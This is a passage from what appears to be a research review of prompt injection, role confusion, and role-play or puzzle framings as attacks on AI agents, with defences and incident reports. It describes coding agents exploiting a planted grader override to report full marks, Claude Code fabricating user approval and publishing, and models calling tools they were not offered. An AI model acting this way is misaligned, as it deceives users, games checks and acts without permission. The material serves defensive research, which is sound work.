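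charlescye argues that this correlation must be causal. Compliance cannot have caused the Userness reading, because the researchers took the reading before the model wrote anything. A hidden third factor would have to vary with the true label when the words stay the same, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence whether the model complies. In his view, any realistic factor of that kind either is the role or is part of it.

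The last step in Ye's argument depends on what "role" includes. A template that resembles a user's turn also separates the command from the surrounding article and makes it look like something to carry out. A genuine user label does the same. The regression controls for the declared role but not for how clearly the template sets the command apart. Ye's conclusion follows if "this is an instruction to carry out" counts as part of "this is the user speaking". But the definition matters to developers, because a model that became better at identifying speakers might still obey any text that looked enough like an instruction. Mogford's tests do not settle this point because they used only forged reasoning.

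### What role confusion means for permission

People grant an agent permission through the user role. If the model mistakes a line in a web page for the user's words, that line gains the user's authority. If it mistakes the line for its own reasoning, it may treat the question of permission as already decided. Both mistakes occurred in the forged-reasoning attacks on agents. The hidden command averaged 51% Userness and the forged justification averaged 84% CoTness, although both arrived as tool output.

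This is a failure to identify who said something. The runtime had recorded the source correctly, but the record did not determine what the model did. By contrast, no style of writing could get past the session check in Quarkslab's repaired medical assistant.

Role confusion does not require an attacker. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a June 2026 account of the research, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later follows it as if the user had sent it. They warn that a model could produce its own approval this way, bypassing the human. They did not test such cases with their probes, so the link to role confusion is an interpretation.

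They also report that the leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning. They believe these models have learned to distrust reasoning that does not sound like their own, rather than become better at recognising roles. charlescye suspects, from anecdotal observation, that heavy training against attacks makes models trust their reasoning less in general. Their written reasoning would then be a poorer guide to their actions, and so less useful to monitor.

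An authorization can also seem more trustworthy than it is after one program summarizes it for another. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu found that models acting as safety monitors generally approved risky actions more often when a handoff omitted that an authorization was unverified. Hu's remedy is to keep the verification status as structured data attached to the claim throughout the system, so that it does not depend on a summarizer's wording. Instructing the monitors to reject unverified authorizations was less reliable, because some models remained vulnerable and others began to refuse legitimate requests.

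### Imitated role markers

An attacker can also imitate the label itself. ChatInject, an attack that Chang, Jun and Lee published in 2025, formats injected text to resemble the markers that separate roles in a model's input. Runtimes commonly sanitize such markers when a user types them, but an imitation can still influence the model.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Across 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, ChatInject hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B agent 46% of the time and a Llama-3.1-8B agent 30%. It was the most successful of the five prewritten attacks tested on each model. The Qwen agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks under ChatInject, 32% compared with 46% to 50% under the other attacks.

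These models have only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The result fits the account by Ye et al., in which false signs of a role are enough to sway a model. But He et al. did not measure Userness, so they cannot tell whether role confusion was the reason.

### Training models to rank their sources

The most direct response is to train models to respect the labels. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to prioritize instructions from more privileged roles when instructions conflict. OpenAI still ranks instructions by role and used this training for gpt-oss-20b.

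Ye and colleagues cite later work by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to separate roles learned to go by the position of the text instead. Ye and colleagues' own probes of gpt-oss-20b also suggest a reliance on position. Unlabelled text near the start of the input registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly labelled system instruction placed 100 tokens in registered as only 5% system text. They also examined 160 cases in which system and user instructions conflicted. The balance between the two role readings predicted with an AUC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.59 for text length alone.

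He et al. attacked gpt-oss-20b with two automated searches that rewrite an injection after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per task. On 40 AgentDojo task pairs, the TAP search hijacked the model in 50% of cases and the Genetic search in 92.5%. Instruction-hierarchy training therefore does not stop a persistent attacker. The test does not show how much the training helps, because it did not include a version of the model without it.

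Two later training methods did have such a comparison. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that serve the user over hijacked ones, and it lowered the Genetic search's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 17.5% to 12.5%. SecOPD trains a model to imitate how it would act if the injection were absent, and it lowered the rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 70% to 30%. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks also succeeded against larger commercial models, 11% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4.

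### Injection detectors

A developer can screen what an agent reads instead of retraining it. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that detect injected instructions. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction and checks whether the incoming text stops the model from following it. MELON reruns the agent with the user's request masked and attributes any tool call that still appears to the outside text. Two simpler methods only alter the input. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text, and Sandwiching repeats the user's task after it. He et al. compared all six methods on Qwen3-4B with five prewritten attacks.

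| Defence | Hijacked by ChatInject | Hijacked, average of five attacks | User's task finished under attack | User's task finished with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.4% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 0.2% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.4% | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 30.2% | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
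| MELON | 6.0% | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every ChatInject attempt but let 31% through when the injection imitated tool descriptions. A low success rate for one attack is therefore poor evidence that a defense will stop another. Spotlighting made almost no difference to ChatInject on this model, perhaps because the attack fakes the kind of boundary that Spotlighting adds.

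When the classifiers and DataSentinel flag an email or a web page, they discard all of it, including the information the user needed. Their hijacking rates don't measure this loss. With PromptGuard, the agent finished only a quarter of its tasks under attack, well below the undefended agent's rate. An attacker could still use an injection to stop the agent's work, even without being able to steal anything.

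All of these figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence, so they show the detectors' best-case performance. They also come from researchers who were proposing a competing method.

### More training examples, weaker agents

That method came out of an unexpected result about training data. Developers often harden an agent by running an automated attack tool against it, collecting every injection that works, and training the agent to resist them. In a study published in November 2026, He and colleagues found that the tool that discovered more working attacks produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons.

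Two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, generated the injections. Each trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when the target agent carries out the attacker's task. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice task pairs. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. Against Llama, the tools collected similar numbers of working injections, 1,783 and 1,671.

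The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy recorded actions from runs without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task and earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo task pairs with three attacks absent from training (ChatInject, TAP and Genetic). The table gives the number of pairs on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, an attack tool the researchers built afterwards.

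| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE-Red's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

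The main result is in the first row, where the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection could be hijacked on 47.5% of the pairs, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. The other differences between the two tools amount to one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The Llama collections were also too similar in size for those rows to show much about the effect of having more examples. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore describe known weak spots, not ordinary use. The comparison is also between two trained agents, so it does not show that training made either one more vulnerable than it would have been without training.

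He and colleagues suggest that the tools kept finding the same trick. An attack model that succeeds by claiming, for example, that the user's task is already finished can keep earning its reward by repeating that claim in other tasks. Both tools reward or encourage variety, but they measure variety by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attack model met the variety requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants learns to resist one trick but may remain vulnerable to others.

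To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, and they reduced those descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained ChatInject attacks that the tools had never seen. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stayed flat or fell after the early stages.

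PIPETTE-Red adds a reward for novelty. The extra reward is *s*(1 − *E*), where *s* is 1 if an injection succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *E* scores how fully known strategies explain it. A successful injection that copies a known strategy therefore gets almost no extra reward. PIPETTE-Red's scores on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and its injections produced the most resistant agent in every row of the table.

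PIPETTE-Red's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Variety is a plausible reason for the difference but not a proven one, since the researchers acknowledge that the tools also sample attacks differently. Language models described the strategies and scored them, and the researchers designed PIPETTE-Red to do well on that kind of score.

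Training also made the agents worse at ordinary work, which the hijacking counts don't measure. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections cut the share of attack-free tasks that Llama finished from 40% to 15%. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains an instruction is hard to hijack but not very useful. The reward in reinforcement learning does not fully prevent giving up, because an agent that ignores the injection and then stops early earns 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

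The full PIPETTE method therefore trains the agent to reason, before it acts, about whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorized. The training also scores individual tokens by comparing how likely each would be if the agent were told to ignore the injection and if it were told to follow it. The resulting Qwen3-4B agent finished 65% of attack-free tasks, compared with 62% for the original, and the five prewritten attacks hijacked it less than 1% of the time on average.

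The adaptive searches still hijacked PIPETTE agents on up to 10% of the 40 pairs, across three models. A small 4-billion-parameter model wrote those attacks without instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a more capable attacker might do better. The agent also checks authorization in its reasoning, the text that CoT Forgery imitates. None of the seven attacks that He and colleagues list for AgentDojo specifically targets that reasoning.

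## Experiments on requests recast as fiction, role-play or puzzles

A model can identify the user correctly and still misjudge what the user is asking for. In the leaving-party example, the model later mistook a story for a real approval. Most experiments study the reverse, where someone presents a real request as a scene, a professional exercise or a game, and the model does something it would otherwise refuse or avoid. Many of these tests count only harmful text, though a few count tool calls, which matter more for agents.

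### Goal and framing

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, treat a prompt *X* as a function of two factors that nobody can observe directly:

*X* = *S*(*G*, *F*).

The goal *G* is what the user wants done, and the framing *F* is how the prompt presents it. Someone who wants a guide to cheating in online exams can ask for one outright, or ask for a film script in which a character cheats. The idea of framing comes from psychology, where people respond differently to a treatment described as having 90% survival than to the same treatment described as having 10% mortality.

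In this account, the goal fixes the task, and with it the benefits *r* and penalties *b* of carrying the task out. The framing supplies a set of weights, *ω*(*F*), which determine how much each consideration counts. The model complies when the weighted total exceeds a learned threshold *U*:

*ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*.

In an invented example, the guide to cheating scores +4 for usefulness and −6 for safety, and the threshold is 0. If a plain request gives each consideration a weight of 0.5, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If the film script shifts the weights to 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for safety, the total is +1 and the model complies, even though the guide is just as harmful.

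The equation is a hypothesis, since Farzam and colleagues did not measure the weights or the threshold in any model. Goal and framing are also harder to separate than the notation suggests. A screenwriter who wants a believable scene and a cheat who wants a method that works could send the same request for a film script, and the model would receive the same *X* from both despite their different goals.

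### A detector that examines the framing

If the framing is what changes the model's answer, a detector could look for suspicious framings and ignore the goal. To build one, Farzam and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, sometimes changing the framing but keeping the goal, and sometimes changing the goal but keeping the framing. They also added each goal as a bare request, which gave them 6,269 prompts.

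They then trained a small network that reads the hidden states of an unmodified language model and produces two lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training makes the goal numbers similar for prompts with the same goal and different for prompts with different goals, and does the same for framing. It also penalises overlap between the two lists and requires them to jointly preserve the original hidden state.

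The separation was only partial. In Llama-3-8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal numbers and the framing for 18%. In the framing numbers, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation and the goal for 18%.

The detector, FrameShield, compares the framing numbers of a new prompt with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales them into a vector *z* and computes a score:

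*s* = ‖*z* − *PP*ᵀ*z*‖².

Here *PP*ᵀ*z* is the part of *z* that lies along the main directions in which harmless prompts vary. The score measures what remains, so a prompt scores high if its framing varies in ways that harmless framings rarely do. FrameShield flags any prompt whose score is above the 95th percentile.

The better version of FrameShield classified between 74% and 94% of prompts correctly, depending on which of eight small open models supplied the hidden states. JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads hidden states, scored between 59% and 75%. On Qwen2.5-7B, FrameShield scored 94% against JBShield's 66%, but on Llama-3-8B the scores were 76% and 75%. Accuracy also depended heavily on which layer of the model the detector read. On Llama-2-7B, it was 58% at the last layer and 80% at a layer the researchers chose using labelled harmful and harmless examples.

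These tests involved no tools, so they show how well FrameShield sorts prompts but not whether it would prevent an action. Because the detector ignores the goal of a request, it can handle goals it has never seen, but it can also flag a harmless request whose framing resembles an attack.

### What role-play changes inside a model

One explanation for why recasting works is that role-play stops the model from detecting that the request is harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, looked for signs of this in four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They took harmful requests from two standard benchmarks and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. They placed both versions in four role-play settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise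 and historical case analysis. All four are professional roles, so the study provides little evidence about stories.

Models refused between 41% and 99% of the plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark, but only between 0% and 10% of the same requests in role-play, averaged over the four settings. For three of the models, the plain requests came with a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which may account for some of the difference. Gemma does not accept system messages, so this did not affect its comparison.

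To see what happened inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the harmful requests and subtracted the average for their harmless counterparts. Let *d* be that difference for plain requests, and *d*′ the difference for the same requests in role-play. The measure is

*ρ* = (*d*′ · *d*) / ‖*d*‖².

A value near 1 means that role-play leaves the original contrast between harmful and harmless at about full strength, and a value near 0 means that it almost eliminates the contrast. The researchers measured this once over the words of the request and once over the tokens that introduce the model's answer.

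When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the contrast at the request stayed strong, with *ρ* between 0.75 and 0.80 in the later layers, but it fell to between 0.09 and 0.14 where the response begins. When the model refused despite the role-play, *ρ* at the start of the response was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. These figures come from one benchmark and the three models that refused often enough under role-play to allow a comparison.

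So the models still contained information distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but it had less influence when they began to answer. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that role-play fools the model. It also fits the equation proposed by Farzam and colleagues, in which the harm stays the same but its weight changes.

However, the strong contrast at the request is weaker evidence than it looks. The harmful and harmless versions use different words, so their hidden states would almost always differ at those words. These models also process text from left to right, so role-play instructions placed after the request cannot change the hidden states at the request. Some of the contrast would therefore remain even if the model later misjudged the request as a whole.

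The interventions are more informative because they change the hidden states without changing the prompt. Adding back the missing contrast where the answer begins restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. When the contrast was removed from plain requests, models failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them. The researchers built and tested these two edits on the same requests, so these results are exploratory. In a later test on requests held back for the purpose, Chowdhury and colleagues edited three of Llama's attention heads, components that move information between tokens. They replaced the heads' outputs with those produced when the scenario is absent, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50 to 63).

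They also split each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and its output. With no persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12, so the persona mattered less than the scenario or the closing instructions.

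The experiment cannot exclude another explanation, which is that a model might recognize that a request is harmful but also treat the professional role as permission. Intelligence analysts and security testers do handle dangerous material legitimately, and all four settings hint at that kind of authority. The model's error would then be about authorization, because it would be accepting an unverified claim about someone's job as a credential. Comparing professional roles with stories that imply no authority could help separate the two explanations.

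### Coding agents and the task as they understand it

Mouzouni (2026), in *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, tested whether recasting a task changes what an agent does. The study ran about 10,000 trials with seven models in isolated containers, where the agents could read and write files and execute commands. The same user message in every trial asked the agent to write a function that passes the tests, run the tests and submit the score. But Mouzouni had planted a flaw in the program that ran the tests. If a certain override file was present, the program reported full marks whether or not the function worked.

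The system prompt gave the agent a role, told it to respect all rules and access policies, and included one sentence that varied across 37 conditions. The table shows how often the agents exploited the flaw in five of these conditions. Ranges cover repeated runs of about 50 trials each.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engineering task | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0% | 0% |
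| Puzzle | 38–40% | 20% | 8–10% | 0% | 0% |
| Security contest | 32–34% | 8–10% | 10–14% | 14% | 0% |
| Engineering task that may contain hidden surprises | 22% | 10–12% | 4–6% | 4% | 0% |
| Engineering task with an instruction to check for hidden files | 18% | 13% | 6–12% | 4–10% | 0% |

Most of the other sentences had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 0% with offers of a bonus, threats of dismissal and deadlines. It was also 0% with an instruction to list every file on the system, which should have made the override file easier to find. Mouzouni concludes that agents judge an action by whether it fits the task as they understand it. An engineer has no reason to use a hidden file, but someone solving a puzzle may see finding it as progress.

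Mouzouni offers this as a description of the pattern and acknowledges that the framing might instead encourage exploration in general or make the rule less prominent. The study also does not show which part of the puzzle framing matters, because the same sentence called the task a puzzle and suggested that there was something to find. The other conditions suggest that the invitation to search may matter more than the idea of a game. Mentioning hidden surprises raised the rate to 22% even though the agent was still cast as an engineer, while calling the task a coding contest, with nothing hidden, produced a rate of only 4%.

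This is a different kind of change from the one in the equation by Farzam and colleagues. The user's words stayed the same, but the developer's instructions added something new to look for, so the goal may have changed along with the framing. The developer has the authority to define the task, so an agent told to hunt for hidden things could reasonably infer that it may open hidden files. Using a hidden file to report full marks for a function that doesn't work is harder to defend, since the user asked for a working function.

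Mouzouni counted a trial as exploitation if any tool call contained a word such as "override" or "bypass", so an agent that opened the file out of curiosity could count the same as one that used it to cheat. Mouzouni also expects the method to miss some exploits, and there is no full record of the main trials to check the scores against.

When the system prompt said that the environment was a sandbox and not a production system, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in 2% of trials. This was the top of its normal range, so the statement had no detectable effect. With 50 trials, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a few percentage points, but it was unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the puzzle's. It tested only an explicit statement from the developer about a coding task, so the result does not extend to agents that decide by themselves that they are in a simulation,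 as Claude models did when they mistook real systems for one.

The rates also depended on how easy the flaw was to exploit. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4, a single command could reveal a secret that unlocked full marks. The agent exploited this in 12% of trials with the ordinary engineering prompt, 68% with the puzzle and 80% with the security contest. When exploiting the flaw required finding and understanding a configuration file, the rates were 0%, 2% and 4%. GPT-5-mini exploited none of the flaws in the follow-up, although it had used the override file in 8% to 14% of the main trials with the puzzle and contest framings. Differences of that size between models may not be stable.

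Mouzouni also reports an earlier, exploratory test of role-play on a single task. Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in none of 50 trials when the prompt only gave it a character to play, but in all 50 trials when the prompt also gave the character permission to ignore limits. Mouzouni infers that the character contributed nothing. The test does not establish this, because none of the three reported conditions, which included a neutral baseline, gave the permission without the character. But the result resembles the finding by Chowdhury and colleagues that a persona has little effect compared with the instructions around it.

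### Harmful tasks carried out with tools

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose users asked for something harmful from the start, unlike the coding agents, which took a shortcut while doing a legitimate job. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that checks which tools an agent calls, with what arguments, in what order and to what effect. They gave the 176 harmful requests in its public test set to Qwen3.5-9B, first directly and then after another model had recast each request in a scenario chosen to make refusal less likely.

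| Result | Direct requests | Recast requests |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the harmful task completed | 25.6% | 32.7% |
| Runs in which the agent refused at some point | 89.2% | 81.2% |
| Runs with at least one unsafe action | 30.7% | 40.3% |

Recasting led to about 14 fewer refusals and 17 more runs with an unsafe action. A run can include both a refusal and an unsafe action, because an agent may carry out several steps before it stops. Counting only refusals would therefore make this agent look safer than it was, even with direct requests.

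The effect varied by type of task. Completion rose from 32% to 58% for drug-related tasks, changed by less than half a percentage point for fraud and harassment tasks, and fell slightly for hate-related tasks. Peng and colleagues also told the rewriting model to make clear how each step depended on the one before. Clearer instructions could help a small agent finish more of a task even if it was no less likely to refuse. The study did not test requests with the same added detail but no scenario, so we can't tell how much of the change in completion came from the scenario and how much from the clearer instructions. The fall in refusals is harder to explain by clearer instructions alone.

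The example scenarios that Peng and colleagues give for this model present a request as a practical problem to solve, so this isn't mainly evidence about fiction either. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for weaknesses in 18 combinations of coding agent, model and test suite. They confirmed fictional reframing as a weakness in only 2 combinations, compared with 15 for false claims of authorization.

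### Refused fiction and narrated actions

A model that treats fictional framing as a warning sign will refuse some requests for genuine fiction. For example, a crime writer may want a convincingly detailed scene in which an accountant forges an approval, but not intend to use the method. None of these five studies measured how often models refuse genuine fiction.

The nearest figures come from Chowdhury and colleagues' attempts to undo the effect of role-play. When they shifted the models' hidden states to cancel the scenario's influence, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The edit made the models more likely to refuse in general but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These figures do not provide an estimate for novelists, because the requests came in professional settings and no company had deployed the edit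 as a safeguard.

FrameShield has a similar drawback, because its threshold is set to flag roughly 5% of harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught every attack, it would still raise about 50 false alarms for each one. The false alarm rate could be higher for fiction, because FrameShield flags framings that are rare among its harmless examples, and one of the published attack examples is a film script. Farzam and colleagues report accuracy for mixed sets of prompts but no separate result for creative writing.

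A useful test would put harmless and harmful requests into the same stories, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with professional roles. One request might ask the model to describe an accountant's nervousness as she hands over a forged form, while its counterpart might ask for a forgery method that would work in real life. Testers could then count how often the model refuses the first kind of request and answers the second. They would also have to check the quality of the prose, since a model can avoid a formal refusal by writing a scene too vague to be useful.

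Agents can also narrate an action instead of performing it, a mistake that ordinary chatbots cannot make. Suppose the head of finance has been playing a game in which the office agent speaks as a Victorian clerk, and she then asks it to make a real refund of €1,800 on order 4471. The agent replies in character that the clerk has sent the money, but it never writes a tool call, so the customer receives nothing. On the next round, the agent reads its own reply and may treat the refund as done.

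The five studies don't measure this error either. AgentHarm would score such a run as an incomplete task, just like a run in which the agent tried and failed. The error should be fairly easy to measure, because the runtime logs every tool call. A tester could set ordinary tasks inside a role-play and count how often the agent claims a result without a corresponding call in the log.

### How far the results apply to current agents

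The evidence about internal mechanisms comes from small open models, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in the main experiments. Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on the leading closed models because they don't have the weights. Those models may resist role-play, or fail to resist it, for different reasons.

Attacks that elicit harmful text sometimes transfer between models. Peng and colleagues took scenarios found in three small open models and added them to an existing automated jailbreak method. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate rose from 75.5% to between 81.5% and 89%. Against GPT-5, it changed from 21.5% to 10%, 15.5% or 49%, depending on which small model supplied the scenarios. A framing that works against one model can therefore have no effect on another, or even make an attack less effective. These experiments tested harmful text. Peng and colleagues ran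 the agent benchmark only on Qwen3.5-9B.

Refusals also fell much less in that agent test, by 8 points, than in most of the text comparisons by Chowdhury and colleagues. The models, requests and scenarios all differed, so these results do not show that agents resist framing better than chatbots do. A fair comparison would require testing one model on the same recast requests with and without tools.

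The coding study includes larger commercial models, but its results are already dated. Its only Claude model is Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest rates. Mouzouni also compared four OpenAI models on the puzzle, the security contest, the two hidden-file conditions and a security-tester role. Average exploitation was lower in models released later, falling from 9.2% for o4-mini (April 2025) to 6.8% for GPT-5-mini (August 2025), 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0% for GPT-5.4-nano (both March 2026). Better safety training could explain the decline, but the smallest model may have been unable to work out the exploit. The newer models might also respond differently to other framings.

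GPT-4.1 never exploited the flaw in 1,850 trials, which Mouzouni attributes mainly to the model's tendency to stay inside the task directory. A developer can enforce the same boundary for any model by running the agent under an account that cannot access other directories.

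## Incidents in which text or a mistaken reading stood in for permission

Mouzouni's coding agents worked in isolated containers, so nothing they did could affect anyone else. Other agents have acted without permission on live websites, customers' accounts and the servers of companies that had no part in the task. In some of these cases, the model misjudged who had written a message or whether a system was real. In others, the model did nothing unusual, and the fault was in software that accepted its output without validating it or skipped an identity check.

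### An instruction the user never gave

Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, uses coding agents to write and publish small websites. In January 2026 he asked Anthropic's Claude Code to preview a draft article on his own computer and list the five worst errors. The agent listed five bad typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again (Dwyer, 2026, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*).

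In a second, milder case, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking the agent, picking out the best fare and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

The agent itself asserted that it had approval to publish. Nobody had attacked it, and no document had misled it. Dwyer had switched off Claude Code's usual confirmation prompts, so the agent could already publish the site without asking him. The only thing that should have stopped it was that he had not told it to publish.

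In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful Nvidia processor, and then attributed the order to the user. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress to the project's history, and then treated its own words as the user's consent.

Dwyer at first blamed the runtime. He thought Claude Code was storing some of the model's own text under the user label, so the model was reading its record correctly when it said the user had spoken. He inferred this partly from the model's confidence, which is weak evidence, because a model that had misread a correctly labelled message would be just as confident. Readers then told him of similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and he added an update that left the question open. The mistake also seems to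 occur mostly in long conversations near the context window limit.

The other explanation is that the model wrote a sentence in the user's style during its own turn and later mistook it for the user's. This would be role confusion, consistent with the experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which style outweighed labels. "Please deploy" is how people talk to an agent and would be odd in a model's reasoning. Both explanations may be partly true. Because tool results reach Claude inside user messages, a program's notice could arrive where the model expects a person's reply.

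The stored conversation would show which error occurred in a given case. If "Please deploy" is in an assistant message, the model misread its own words, and if it is in a user message, the runtime mislabelled the model's words as the user's. A screenshot like the one Dwyer published shows only what the interface displayed.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Dwyer in public. In April 2026 it published a postmortem on other faults in Claude Code. One, as InfoQ (2026) summarises it, was a caching bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning, so that Claude worked with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic introduced the bug on 26 March, two months after Dwyer's first case, so it cannot explain that case, although such a bug might well make a model lose track of who had asked for what.

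Many readers told Dwyer that he had given the agent too much access. He replied that this missed the point, because confusion about who said what is a separate fault from loose permissions. He is right about that, but the readers' remedy would still have worked. Requiring a confirmation that only Dwyer could give would have stopped the publication, whether the model or the runtime was to blame. It would not have helped with the flight search, where the agent dropped a task because of an answer nobody gave, since a permission check applies only when an agent tries to act.

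### Software that let the model set its own limits

Unlike Dwyer, who had chosen to let his agent act freely, Piotr Czapla of the research company Answer.AI had limited what his agent could do, but the agent's software did not enforce the limit. In *The unauthorized tool call problem*, Czapla (2026) describes a session in February or earlier in which Claude 4.5 called a function that he had not given it. The model made up the arguments, the function ran, and a new note appeared in his document.

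The call went through because the runtime kept the list of tool descriptions it sent to the model separate from the collection of functions it could run. When tools run on the user's own machine, a developer can easily shorten the list and leave the collection unchanged. The runtime then runs any function in the collection that the model names, without checking the list, so the restriction exists only in the text the model reads.

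To demonstrate this, Czapla offered Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool for reading web pages and left a second function, `read_secret`, in the environment. He turned off a check that Answer.AI had already added to its library, and told the model that it could use the second function. The model listed the function among its tools and called it when he asked. In another test, he connected Claude Sonnet to his account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and allowed it only to list reported problems. The model called a different function, which returned his email address.

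Adding an exclamation mark to one message was enough to make Opus 4.6 decline, and Czapla writes that models refuse such requests nearly every time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call in about half of his attempts. He also got Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to call tools they had not been offered, though with more contrived messages. The demonstration shows that the call can happen but gives little idea of how often it would. A developer who tests for the flaw by asking the model to misbehave will usually see a refusal and may conclude that the software is safe.

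The flaw undermines a common defence against injection, which is to avoid giving one agent tools that are dangerous in combination. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' web pages gets no access to secrets. If the runtime will run any function the model names, a malicious page can bypass this restriction just by getting the model to name a withheld function.

Czapla's fix is a single check of the name in the tool call against the list of offered tools. If the name is not on the list, the software blanks it and the call fails. OpenAI instead normally constrains its models while they write, so that they can only produce calls that match the descriptions of the offered tools. When Czapla tried Anthropic's version of this, it accepted no more than 20 tools. Even with 15, it took a minute to prepare and then doubled the time for each response.

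Neither method checks whether the arguments are acceptable. Under OpenAI's constraint, a GPT model that could not call the forbidden function wrote the function's name into the address field of the page reader. That was harmless, but a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI shows what can happen when software accepts an argument without checking it. Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs on the user's computer, executes commands in a sandbox that is supposed to let them write only within the folder where the user started the session.

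According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could take the boundary of the writable area from the model's output. A tool call in Codex can include a working directory, the folder in which a command should run. The software could treat that directory as the top of the writable area even if it lay outside the user's folder, so a model could gain write access to another folder by naming it as the working directory. In the notation of the access-control argument, the set of permitted calls depended on *m*, the model's output, when it should have depended only on *a*, the authenticated facts.

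The flaw allowed Codex to write files and run commands anywhere the user had permission to, but it did not affect a separate restriction on network access. GitHub rated its severity 8.6 out of 10, while NIST had not published its own score. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) dates the advisory to 19 September 2025. OpenAI's fix, in version 0.39.0, bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session and converts the path to a standard form before comparing it.

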